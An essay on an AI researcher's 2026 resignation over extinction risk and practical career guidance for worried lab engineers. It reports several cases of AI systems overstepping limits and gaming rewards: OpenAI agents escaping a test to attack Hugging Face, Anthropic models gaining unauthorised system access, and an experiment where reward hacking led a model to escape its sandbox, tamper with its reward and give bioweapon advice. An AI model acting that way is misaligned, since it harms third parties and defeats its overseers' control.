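*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the thread had passed 150 million views by 10 September. That is roughly 25 times the 6.1 million views that *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports for Leike's resignation post. X counts views rather than readers, so nobody knows how many people read the argument.

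### Hubinger and Marks

Hubinger and Marks, the Anthropic safety researchers who publicly backed Coxon, kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that he also said today's models pose a relatively low risk and that he worried about future systems that improve themselves.

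Marks, who leads one of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He also said that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

These replies answered the obvious suspicion that Coxon, a recent arrival, was exaggerating what his colleagues thought. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it. Only someone who had stayed at Anthropic could confirm in this way what people there still believed. But Hubinger was responding to the resignation, and without it the same words from him would probably have reached far fewer people. Because the effect depended on both the resignation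 and the reply, it is hard to use as evidence that either leaving or staying is better.

### What was already under way

Several developments that people associate with Coxon began before he resigned. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Both later paused some training too.

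More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had also signed a letter that July asking the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when Coxon quit, Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed banning superintelligent models. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had given their own warning a few days earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon can't have caused any of this, and he acknowledged part of it in his thread, where he credited the Hugging Face attack with making agreements between the labs more feasible.

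These events probably also explain much of the thread's reach. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings didn't spread because the public wasn't yet receptive, and that the events of 2026 changed this. Lichtenberg points to the public's dislike of data centres, which was growing when Sharma resigned. In a survey shortly before the thread, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills.

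Lichtenberg's other, less flattering explanation is what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy a visible crowd instead of relying on their own judgement. A small accident can then decide which post attracts the crowd. If the thread spread that way, its reach is weak evidence of how persuasive it was, and an engineer who copied every detail of Coxon's exit might still get an audience the size of Sharma's.

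Coxon probably deserves most of the credit for the timing. The worry, the incidents and several of the proposals predated the thread, which brought them to the attention of politicians and the public in the same week.

### Lawmakers and companies after the thread

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days of the warnings. Some promoted existing bills, such as Ted Lieu's proposal for a compulsory "kill switch". Others made new requests. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, which most of Solender's sources thought had a decent chance.

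House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to use part of them for a narrow bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Late in September the White House settled on a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, with no legal force, and President Trump still opposed regulation that might slow the industry.

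New York's city council went further than Congress did that autumn. On 5 October it questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath, and heard from Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Three of the companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). When asked how likely a catastrophe was, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she didn't know, and that even 1% would be unacceptable. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* also reports her saying that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control, a standard to which campaigners can hold OpenAI. The council was considering whistleblower protection and a city-run kill switch, according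 to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. However, a city has limited power over how a company trains its models.

The heads of the companies changed their language within days of the thread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown at the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Since OpenAI's leaders had voiced alarm before the thread, Coxon more likely hastened these statements than changed anyone's mind.

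Their later conduct was mixed. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt a training run only by proving to a single court that there was an imminent risk, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this power would be very hard to use. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though apparently without letting states halt training themselves. On 18 November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

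Coxon himself came to trust the labs less over the same months. In September he said on American television that the lab leaders were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down, and he suggested letting them regulate themselves while Congress worked on something lasting, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. By November he was saying that the labs pay lip service to slowing down so that their employees won't leave en masse. If he is right about the motive, the labs do fear an exodus but have found that they can prevent one just by saying they want to slow down.

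No wave of resignations by capabilities engineers followed Coxon's thread, though a few colleagues did speak up. Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google, announced his resignation that week and told NBC that there were "no adults in the room". Joe Benton announced his departure from Anthropic around the same time, but he had left in late August, before Coxon, so the thread brought his decision a larger audience but did not prompt it.

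### What the publicity may be worth

The measure used earlier for a departure's direct effect, hours of delay, also gives a rough idea of how much publicity has to achieve. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists Coxon with nine other scientists who resigned and gave warnings. Only Coxon's warning reached an audience of this size, so suppose that a public resignation has a one-in-ten chance of breaking through. Suppose also that a breakthrough makes a month-long slowdown of the whole industry five percentage points more likely. A month is about 720 hours, and so the average gain is

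0.1 × 0.05 × 720 = 3.6 hours

That is about what an ordinary engineer's absence is worth in one year. If a breakthrough instead made the slowdown 50 percentage points more likely, the publicity would be worth 36 hours, far more than the absence.

Both inputs are guesses. One in ten is probably too high, because a list of well-known resignations leaves out people whose warnings nobody noticed. The next person's audience may also be tired of such announcements. Robinson began his essay, written a month after Coxon's thread, by admitting that they had become "something of a cliché". But the calculation also leaves out benefits other than delay, such as better laws or a colleague who moves into safety research.

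The sum also leaves out what the person could have done by staying. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he was not sure he had made the right decision, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might even go back. But nothing he said suggests that he should have continued working on pretraining.

### No wrongdoing and no plan

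Journalists complained that Coxon had told the public to be frightened but had given it nothing to act on. Forlini pointed out that he named no dangerous project that someone could shut down, and produced no emails or examples of managers ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that vague fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public.

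Coxon accepts part of this, and he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he was only saying in public what AI researchers say to one another in private. But the public also learns something from hearing what insiders believe. Outsiders had long suspected that talk of extinction was meant to advertise how powerful the products were. Coxon had little reason to help with that, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Hubinger and Marks then confirmed his account. A legislator can act on the news that a company's own head of alignment research sees no plan for the systems it is trying to build, even without a leaked email.

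Documents are also dangerous to share. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, reportedly over matters involving sensitive information. Forlini herself acknowledges that a thread without evidence may have made it easier for others to speak, because they didn't have to prove their claims.

The criticism that he had no plan is stronger. The thread mentioned agreements on pace and a possible ban on further increases in capability, but it didn't tell ordinary readers what to ask for. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that his later proposals moved from self-regulation to "political action", and to the demand that Anthropic refuse to let its models build their own successors. He had no bill to offer in the first week, when dozens of legislators were looking for something to support.

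Specific proposals haven't guaranteed results either. Hitzig offered alternatives to advertising, and Robinson described a particular failure and asked for two specific changes, but neither received a response close to the one Coxon got. An engineer planning to speak out would still benefit from preparing a short list of demands, mainly to have it ready if attention comes.

### Leaving quietly

Someone who leaves without giving a reason has only the direct effect of their departure on the lab, plus whatever they achieve in their next job. Managers can attribute the departure to money or exhaustion. Colleagues who share the worry don't learn that anyone else acted on it, and people still at the lab have no statement they can endorse the way Hubinger did.

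Someone who leaves quietly can still speak out later, as Benton did after starting his new job, when people were listening. But waiting has drawbacks in a fast-moving field, because a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months and the public's attention moves on. Rotblat waited forty years to tell his full story, long after it could have influenced anyone at Los Alamos.

Publicity is also hard on the person who resigns. Coxon was still giving interviews outside his former employer's offices ten weeks after he resigned, and the AFP reporter who met him there noticed that he sometimes stared into space, although he said he felt fine. An engineer who couldn't bear that, or who has little to add to what Coxon and Hubinger have already said, gives up less by resigning quietly.

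## How to leave: pay, contracts and the next job

An engineer who has decided to leave can lose a lot of money, or the right to stay in the country, by doing things in the wrong order. The safest order is to work out what the shares are worth and when, read the contracts, get legal advice, find the next job, decide what to say, and only then resign.

### Shares and cliffs

Frontier labs pay their technical staff largely in shares. A share grant promises an employee shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments, usually over four years. Restricted stock units turn into shares when they vest. Options give the right to buy shares at a price fixed when the company makes the grant. Many grants have a vesting cliff, a date before which an employee who leaves receives none of the shares. Anthropic's cliff comes after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI shortened its cliff from a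 year to six months in 2025, then told staff that December that it was dropping the cliff.

Suppose an engineer's shares vest at $70,000 a month, close to Anthropic's average stock cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026, with a six-month cliff. An engineer who leaves after four months forfeits $280,000 of shares for work already done, while one who stays two more months leaves with $420,000. Waiting is therefore worth $210,000 a month over those two months. After the cliff, an engineer who leaves keeps all the shares earned so far, and each extra month adds $70,000.

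Losing an ordinary engineer slows a lab by about three hours a year, on the earlier estimate, so two extra months of work speed it up by about half an hour. If the engineer sells the $420,000 of shares, pays 45% in tax and donates the rest, a safety organisation gets $231,000, enough to employ a researcher for most of a year. For someone that close to a vesting cliff, waiting usually does more good, provided the money goes to safety or pays for a move into it. But another instalment is always about to vest, so an engineer who waits for each one will in practice never leave.

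Coxon left Anthropic two months before the November cliff and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could not have made that argument if he had waited for the cliff.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and has not disclosed how many he has. At Stanford on 9 November, a professor asked whether they hurt his credibility. According to NDTV, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money, and that he would donate it if he thought this would change anything. After several days of ridicule, he promised to give the full value to AI safety organisations, though The Standard notes that he didn't specify which ones. By then his reputation had already suffered. Anyone planning to speak publicly should decide what to do with their shares before the first interview.

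### Turning shares into cash

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and the main opportunity is a tender offer, in which the company or its investors offer to buy shares from staff at a set price for a limited time. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share, in which selected current and former employees could sell. These figures come from the company's filing, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so Coxon probably can't turn his pledge into much money until a tender offer or the listing that OpenAI plans for 2027. Before leaving a private lab, an engineer should check whether former employees can take part in tender offers on the same terms as current ones.

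Leavers with stock options may also need a lot of cash at short notice. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89. Someone with 10,000 vested options at that price would pay $28,900 for shares that were worth $883,000 at the close on 20 November. Depending on the type of option, US tax on the whole gain can be due immediately, even if the owner can't yet sell most of the shares. Many companies also give leavers only 90 days to exercise their options before they lapse. An engineer needs to know the deadline and the likely tax bill before giving notice.

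Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 made it much easier for its staff to sell their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results early next year. After that, most will have to use a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to sell a certain number of shares at a set price and date. They can set one up only during a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.

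The lock-up, the agreement that stops insiders from selling straight after a listing, covers former employees as well as current ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out a schedule of releases that runs through 2027. Vested shares follow the same schedule for both groups, so nobody needs to stay at Anthropic just to be able to sell them. The 10b5-1 rule applies to employees, and a leaver should ask the company in writing whether it still applies after their last day. Insider-trading law does still apply, so a former engineer who sells because they know of an unpublished safety failure risks prosecution.

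Unvested shares are what still tie people to Anthropic. At the end of June, staff and other holders had options worth $98.2 billion on paper, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The other $48.1 billion depended on conditions such as continued work. Holders also had restricted stock units.

The paper value of shares also changes quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Gulf News, *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*). By the next day's close they were at $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). An engineer who had used the opening price to budget for two years without pay would have lost 21% of that budget by then. Counting only the after-tax cash from shares already sold is safer.

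An engineer who leaves gives up very little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) creates a class of employee shares with votes on "certain limited matters" and no economic rights. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

### Exit contracts, notice and visas

Exit contracts can do a lot of harm. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose vested shares, and the company could exclude them from tender offers, which would make any shares they kept nearly worthless. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the press published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise unless the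 company had also promised not to criticise them.

Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Even with both companies' statements, an engineer should check the original employment contract, the share plan and each grant notice for any right of the company to buy back or cancel vested shares. Some sign-on bonuses also have to be repaid if the employee leaves within a year.

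Nobody has to sign a new agreement to resign. Companies offer money for a signature, and an engineer who doesn't need the money can decline. In California, an employer offering a separation agreement must generally give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The full period is worth using, because an engineer who promises not to criticise the company may well give up more than the severance pay is worth.

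Engineers already have a duty of confidentiality, which continues after the job ends. It covers model designs, training methods, data and unreleased results. It doesn't usually stop people from giving their own opinion of the danger or their reasons for leaving, and Coxon's thread contained little else. Engineers should keep copies of their own contracts and equity statements, and take nothing else. Sending a work document to a personal account the week before resigning gives the company grounds to sue, even if the engineer never shows it to anyone.

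A non-compete clause bans someone from working for a rival for a time after they leave. California courts won't enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, wherever they signed them. British courts can enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some London staff to them for up to a year on full pay. An independent evaluator or a university is unlikely to count as a rival, but a small research company that trains models might. British employers can also put people on "garden leave", a paid notice period in which they do no work and can't start another job. This suits someone who wants a paid break, but they are still an employee and usually can't speak publicly until it ends.

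Timing matters even more for engineers on work visas. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. They can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files its petition, so the best plan is to have that petition ready before resigning. L-1 visas, which are for transfers within a company, can't be moved to another employer. Leaving may also set back an application for permanent residence. Many small nonprofits have never sponsored a visa, so applicants should ask about sponsorship at the first interview.

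### What whistleblower laws cover

An engineer who wants to report wrongdoing needs their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers act for the company. The nonprofit Psst, which Scott Alexander recommended, is one place to start. Federal law lets an engineer disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

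California has two main protections for whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars an employer from punishing anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, whether to a government agency or to a superior. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most capabilities engineers.

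No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's employees since November. An engineer there who believes the company misled investors about its safeguards may now have a protected complaint, but generally has only 180 days to file a claim if the company retaliates. Staff at private companies such as OpenAI can still report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies may not use contracts to stop them.

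The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and it requires the employer to show that a dismissal was not retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It is most useful to people in the labs' European offices and is unlikely to protect the jobs of those in San Francisco.

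Most of these laws protect people who report something illegal to the authorities or a manager. They mostly don't protect an engineer who talks to a journalist, and in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't. They also generally don't cover worried engineers' most common complaint, that the company is lawfully building something too dangerous to build. None of them would clearly have protected Coxon if he had posted his thread while still employed. Engineers who act together with colleagues have some separate protection under labour law.

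### Where to go next

The safety field is small. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people doing technical AI safety work and about 500 in governance and other roles. The technical side was growing by roughly a fifth each year, which is about 120 new posts annually. More than 1,100 lab employees signed the July letter about pacing AI. If a fifth of them looked for technical safety jobs, they would fill nearly two years' worth of openings at that rate.

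Employers in the field also hire slowly. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet some employers leave posts empty for months rather than risk hiring the wrong person. These accounts come mainly from people with backgrounds in policy, law and operations. Safety organisations can judge a frontier-lab engineer's skills much more easily, so hiring one may take less time. But even a four-month process would take twice as long as the two months an H-1B holder has after leaving a job.

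Independent evaluators such as METR are probably the best fit for many capabilities engineers. Someone who has built reinforcement-learning tasks already knows how to write a test that a model can't easily cheat on. In 2025, METR advertised research and engineering jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000, which is high for a nonprofit but far below total pay at a lab. The drawback is that evaluators depend on the labs for access to unreleased models.

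Research nonprofits give people more freedom to choose a problem. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). These organisations have much less computing power than a lab, so an engineer skilled at running ten thousand chips at once will have little use for that skill there. Work on verifying an international agreement would suit that engineer better, since it includes figuring out how an inspector could tell what a data centre is training.

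Governments need people with firsthand knowledge of training runs, but they pay the least relative to the labs. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States were capped at $195,200 that year, and many posts require citizenship. Still, a regulator can ask much better questions if it has one engineer who has run a large training job. Universities offer the freedom to publish and a good setting for retraining, but many worried engineers think there isn't enough time left to finish a doctorate.

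Advocacy has few jobs for engineers, though a former insider can be more useful there than their lack of political experience suggests. Coxon is leaning toward advocacy. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thinks there isn't enough time for it, and he plans to work for a nonprofit.

An ordinary software job adds nothing to safety directly, but it pays well and is usually quicker to get. It can support someone while they retrain in the evenings or apply to MATS, a twelve-week programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers and takes around a hundred people at a time. The engineer should check what the software is for, because working at a company that sells training tools to the frontier labs may speed them up about as much as working inside one.

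### Staying to earn and give

Some people argue that a worried engineer should keep the job and donate the money. An engineer with a salary of $500,000 and $840,000 a year in vesting shares keeps $737,000 after 45% tax. If they live on $237,000, they can donate the other $500,000, enough to fund two safety researchers at $250,000 each. By the earlier arithmetic, the speed-up from their own work sets the field back by about a tenth of a researcher's year, so they seem to do more good than they would by becoming one average safety researcher. Supporters add that lab shares are worth most in the futures where AI is most powerful, which is also where safety money is most needed.

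The calculation depends on whether another $500,000 produces two more good researchers. The field leaves posts empty despite hundreds of applicants, so it can't easily turn money into researchers. It may also soon have far more money. Stan estimates that the stock market listings of two AI companies would lead to another $40 billion a year in donations. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would match the donations of 800 such engineers.

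Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. The figures it showed prospective investors already included a large non-cash expense, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats as a sign of how much money nonprofits are about to receive. Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. A new fund inside the company holds 5% of the shares, worth about $75 billion at the price on 20 November, and the only example Anthropic gave of what the fund might address was AI's effect on jobs. The fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. A donor who wants to support work that this money won't could therefore give to advocacy, although American donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby.

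Donors and recipients also have a conflict of interest. The engineer can give more when the company's shares rise, and the shares may well fall if a law forces the company to slow down. A safety group that depends on those donations has the same reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks it to. Funding from many sources reduces the problem, but two or three companies account for most of the new wealth.

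Intentions to give can also fade. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, but the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. An engineer who has made no public pledge can drop a plan to give without anyone noticing, and years of high pay make this easier. Moving shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that can only pay out to charities, makes the gift irrevocable. Anthropic used to match some staff donations of shares, so anyone with a matching agreement should check whether it still holds after they leave.

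The argument for staying in order to donate is strongest for engineers who hold large unvested grants, do work that barely advances the frontier, and have already given substantial sums. Vested shares are no reason to stay, because engineers can still donate them after resigning.

### Giving notice

Engineers should wait until after their next vesting date to give notice. American employers can usually end the job on the day someone gives notice, so an engineer who announces on 1 May that they will leave on 1 June may lose whatever was due to vest in between. Before giving notice, they should also have sold enough shares to live on, signed an offer from the next employer and arranged health insurance, which in the United States often ends with the job.

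They should also have decided what to say about leaving. A lawyer can check a public statement for confidential details in an hour or two, and removing a sentence before publication is much easier than defending it afterwards. Engineers who tell their manager first, and close colleagues soon after, may still be able to work with them later. If the company offers an exit agreement in the final meeting, the engineer can take it home before signing.

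Quitting with no new job and no savings is the most common way engineers end up back in capabilities work. After six months of rejections from safety organisations, an engineer with rent to pay may accept an offer from another lab and return to the same work, having lost their unvested shares without doing anything for safety. Moving to a rival that talks more about safety can be just as much of a mistake if the new job is to make its models more capable.

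## Redirecting an engineer's work toward safety

An engineer can also change what they work on without changing employers. How much good this does depends on how much their current job adds to the risk, which is hard to judge from the job title.

### Questions to ask about a job

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints the replies of the eleven experts who answered its question about capabilities roles in 2023. One of them, listed as Expert 6, thought that the label "capabilities" reveals very little about whether a project does harm, and suggested asking about its effects:

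- Does the work bring human-level AI closer? The biggest worry is anything that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. The effect is smaller if the work only suits today's chips, or if other people are about to do the same thing.
- Does it lead others to invest more? An impressive result can attract money and researchers to the whole industry.
- Does it make models more likely to pursue goals that nobody intended? The expert thought that work could make a model more useful without adding to this danger, so long as it didn't improve the model's underlying grasp of the world.
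- Does it help safety research? Some safety methods need capable models. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge work too complicated to check directly.
- How will the company use or disclose the results? Secrecy can remove much of the harm, but secrets leak, and outside safety researchers can't use what they never see.

The expert also asked whether spending more on training now would make later progress less sudden. 80,000 Hours treats this argument about accumulating computing power as a possible exception.

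Expert 6 advised people to avoid work on the main bottlenecks, even if it would be good for their careers, unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. For projects that help both safety and capabilities, the expert suggested talking to others before starting, and expected most of these conversations to end with the project going ahead.

### Four jobs compared

An engineer who makes training more efficient is doing the work that worried Expert 6 most. Safety researchers also benefit a little, because their experiments take less computing time. If a lab gives safety research 5% of its chips, and an engineer gets 10% more computation out of every chip, safety research gains the equivalent of 0.5% of the lab's original computation and everything else gains 9.5%. Keeping the method secret stops rivals from copying it, but the engineer's own lab is already at the frontier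 and will use it in its next training run.

Building reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring that a model trains on, is harder to judge. Good environments speed up progress by making a model better at long, complicated work, but bad ones can make it dangerous. If a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, training reinforces the trick. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a large model on 80 of the company's real environments where cheating was possible. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed space it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither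 did several of Anthropic's public models.

This weakens Expert 6's suggestion that more useful models needn't be more dangerous if their understanding of the world stays the same. The expert wrote before reinforcement learning took up so much of the work. But every environment in the experiment had a known flaw, so the result doesn't show how much harm one flawed environment does in a mostly sound collection. Anthropic's own collection had many flaws. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. An environment builder who finds and repairs such flaws makes the model both safer and more capable.

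Product engineering, such as building a coding assistant around a finished model, hardly changes the model and mainly affects investment. Revenue pays for chips, and a popular product shows rivals how much money there is to make. Another of the eleven experts listed making AI companies look very profitable among the things no decent person should do. But one product engineer among thousands has only a small effect on investment, and some product work, such as detecting misuse, directly reduces harm.

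Security engineers protect the model from theft and, increasingly, prevent it from getting into other people's computers. This work can slow a lab down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened the requirements for the environments in which it trains and tests models. Meeting them took a lot of engineering and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many jobs involving the Astra model had to wait until engineers had moved them to safer systems. Moving them also allowed the research to restart, so even security work doesn't only slow a lab down. It still does best of the four on most of the questions, and its results are usually safe to share. For example, Anthropic has published the precautions it asks outside testers to take, which other companies can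 copy without building a stronger model.

The other experts would weigh this differently. One argued that a single person hardly matters, because the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the field's largest, had about 6,000 authors and one more would add only a six-thousandth. That understates the effect of someone at a frontier lab, where far fewer people do the work that matters. Another expert, replying to this sort of argument, pointed out that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a good deal of the progress. The same expert advised looking at the team as well as the company, since some labs with bad reputations have teams that care about alignment, and labs that talk a lot about safety have large teams working to speed up AI development.

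One expert respondent cared most about whether the leading labs trust each other enough to agree on limits. They considered a capabilities job acceptable if the person could, without deceiving anybody, lower one lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it by about one per cent. Few engineers can do that, and the respondent told anyone who couldn't judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research.

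### When safety work speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example of safety work that turned out to be very good for business. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train systems toward goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one, about 900 times. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

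P(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to get high scores.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November, and the commercial race followed. Researchers had developed RLHF partly to make AI systems do what people want, and customers will pay a great deal for that.

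Critics of the labs expect the next successful alignment technique to go the same way, so a "safety" job may speed up the race as much as an ordinary one. Others reply that alignment will depend on the details of real systems, and that somebody who refuses any work that might improve capabilities will also refuse most of the useful safety work. One of the anonymous experts tentatively took this side, thinking that a complete solution would need methods closely tied to capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI assistants to supervise tasks they couldn't check alone.

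A third expert argued that even if stronger models make alignment research easier, that can be a bad reason to build them sooner. To illustrate, suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, and that humanity has only five years after such AI arrives before someone causes a disaster. Five years of research with the AI would solve half the problem, and the other half would take ten years of work beforehand. If human-level AI is due in eight years, there is already too little time for that earlier work, and bringing the AI forward would leave even less, although research would go twice as fast once it arrived.

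RLHF also shows why an engineer can't judge a project's effect on capabilities by the hours spent on it, since a few people did the original work and a whole industry used it. Before joining a mixed project, it makes sense to ask what the company wants from it. If the product team is eager for the results, the effect on capabilities is probably larger than the project description suggests.

### Moving to a safety team

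An engineer can redirect their work most completely by transferring to a safety team. This requires a vacancy, a safety manager who wants them, and a current manager who will let them go. The current manager's agreement may be the hardest to get if the engineer is good at an important job. One of the anonymous experts urged people to ask specifically about safety teams, and thought employees could shift their jobs toward safety a reasonable fraction of the time.

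Labs don't publish how many engineers ask for a transfer or how many get one. Coxon arranged his transfer within about four months of joining Anthropic, so his short time there didn't prevent it. But he had also worked at OpenAI, and one success is weak evidence about the average applicant's chances.

Companies can move people quickly when managers want to. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set conditions each team had to meet before its members went back to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety that August.

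These moves suggest that ordinary engineers can be useful in security without years of retraining. They are weaker evidence about alignment research, which needs different skills. The moves were also temporary. An engineer who wants to stay after such a rotation should ask before it ends, while the new manager still needs them.

Safety jobs aren't necessarily stable. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke up the team early in 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams. In July the company put safety and research under one executive as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

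Putting safety staff under the head of research could bring them closer to important decisions, but it also lets the person who wants the next model finished decide what they work on. Before accepting a transfer, an engineer should find out who the team reports to, how much computing power it controls, and whether its findings have ever delayed a launch. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn warned that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, while the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. An engineer who moves into safety work should learn such rules on the first day.

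### Changing part of the job

Many engineers could split their time before asking for a full transfer. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary engineer's absence from capabilities work is worth about a tenth of a researcher's year to a safety field of 300 people. An engineer who stays sets the field back by that much, but can make up for it by spending about 9% of their time, or a day a fortnight, on competent safety research. If the field has the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted, making up for it would take nearly a day a week.

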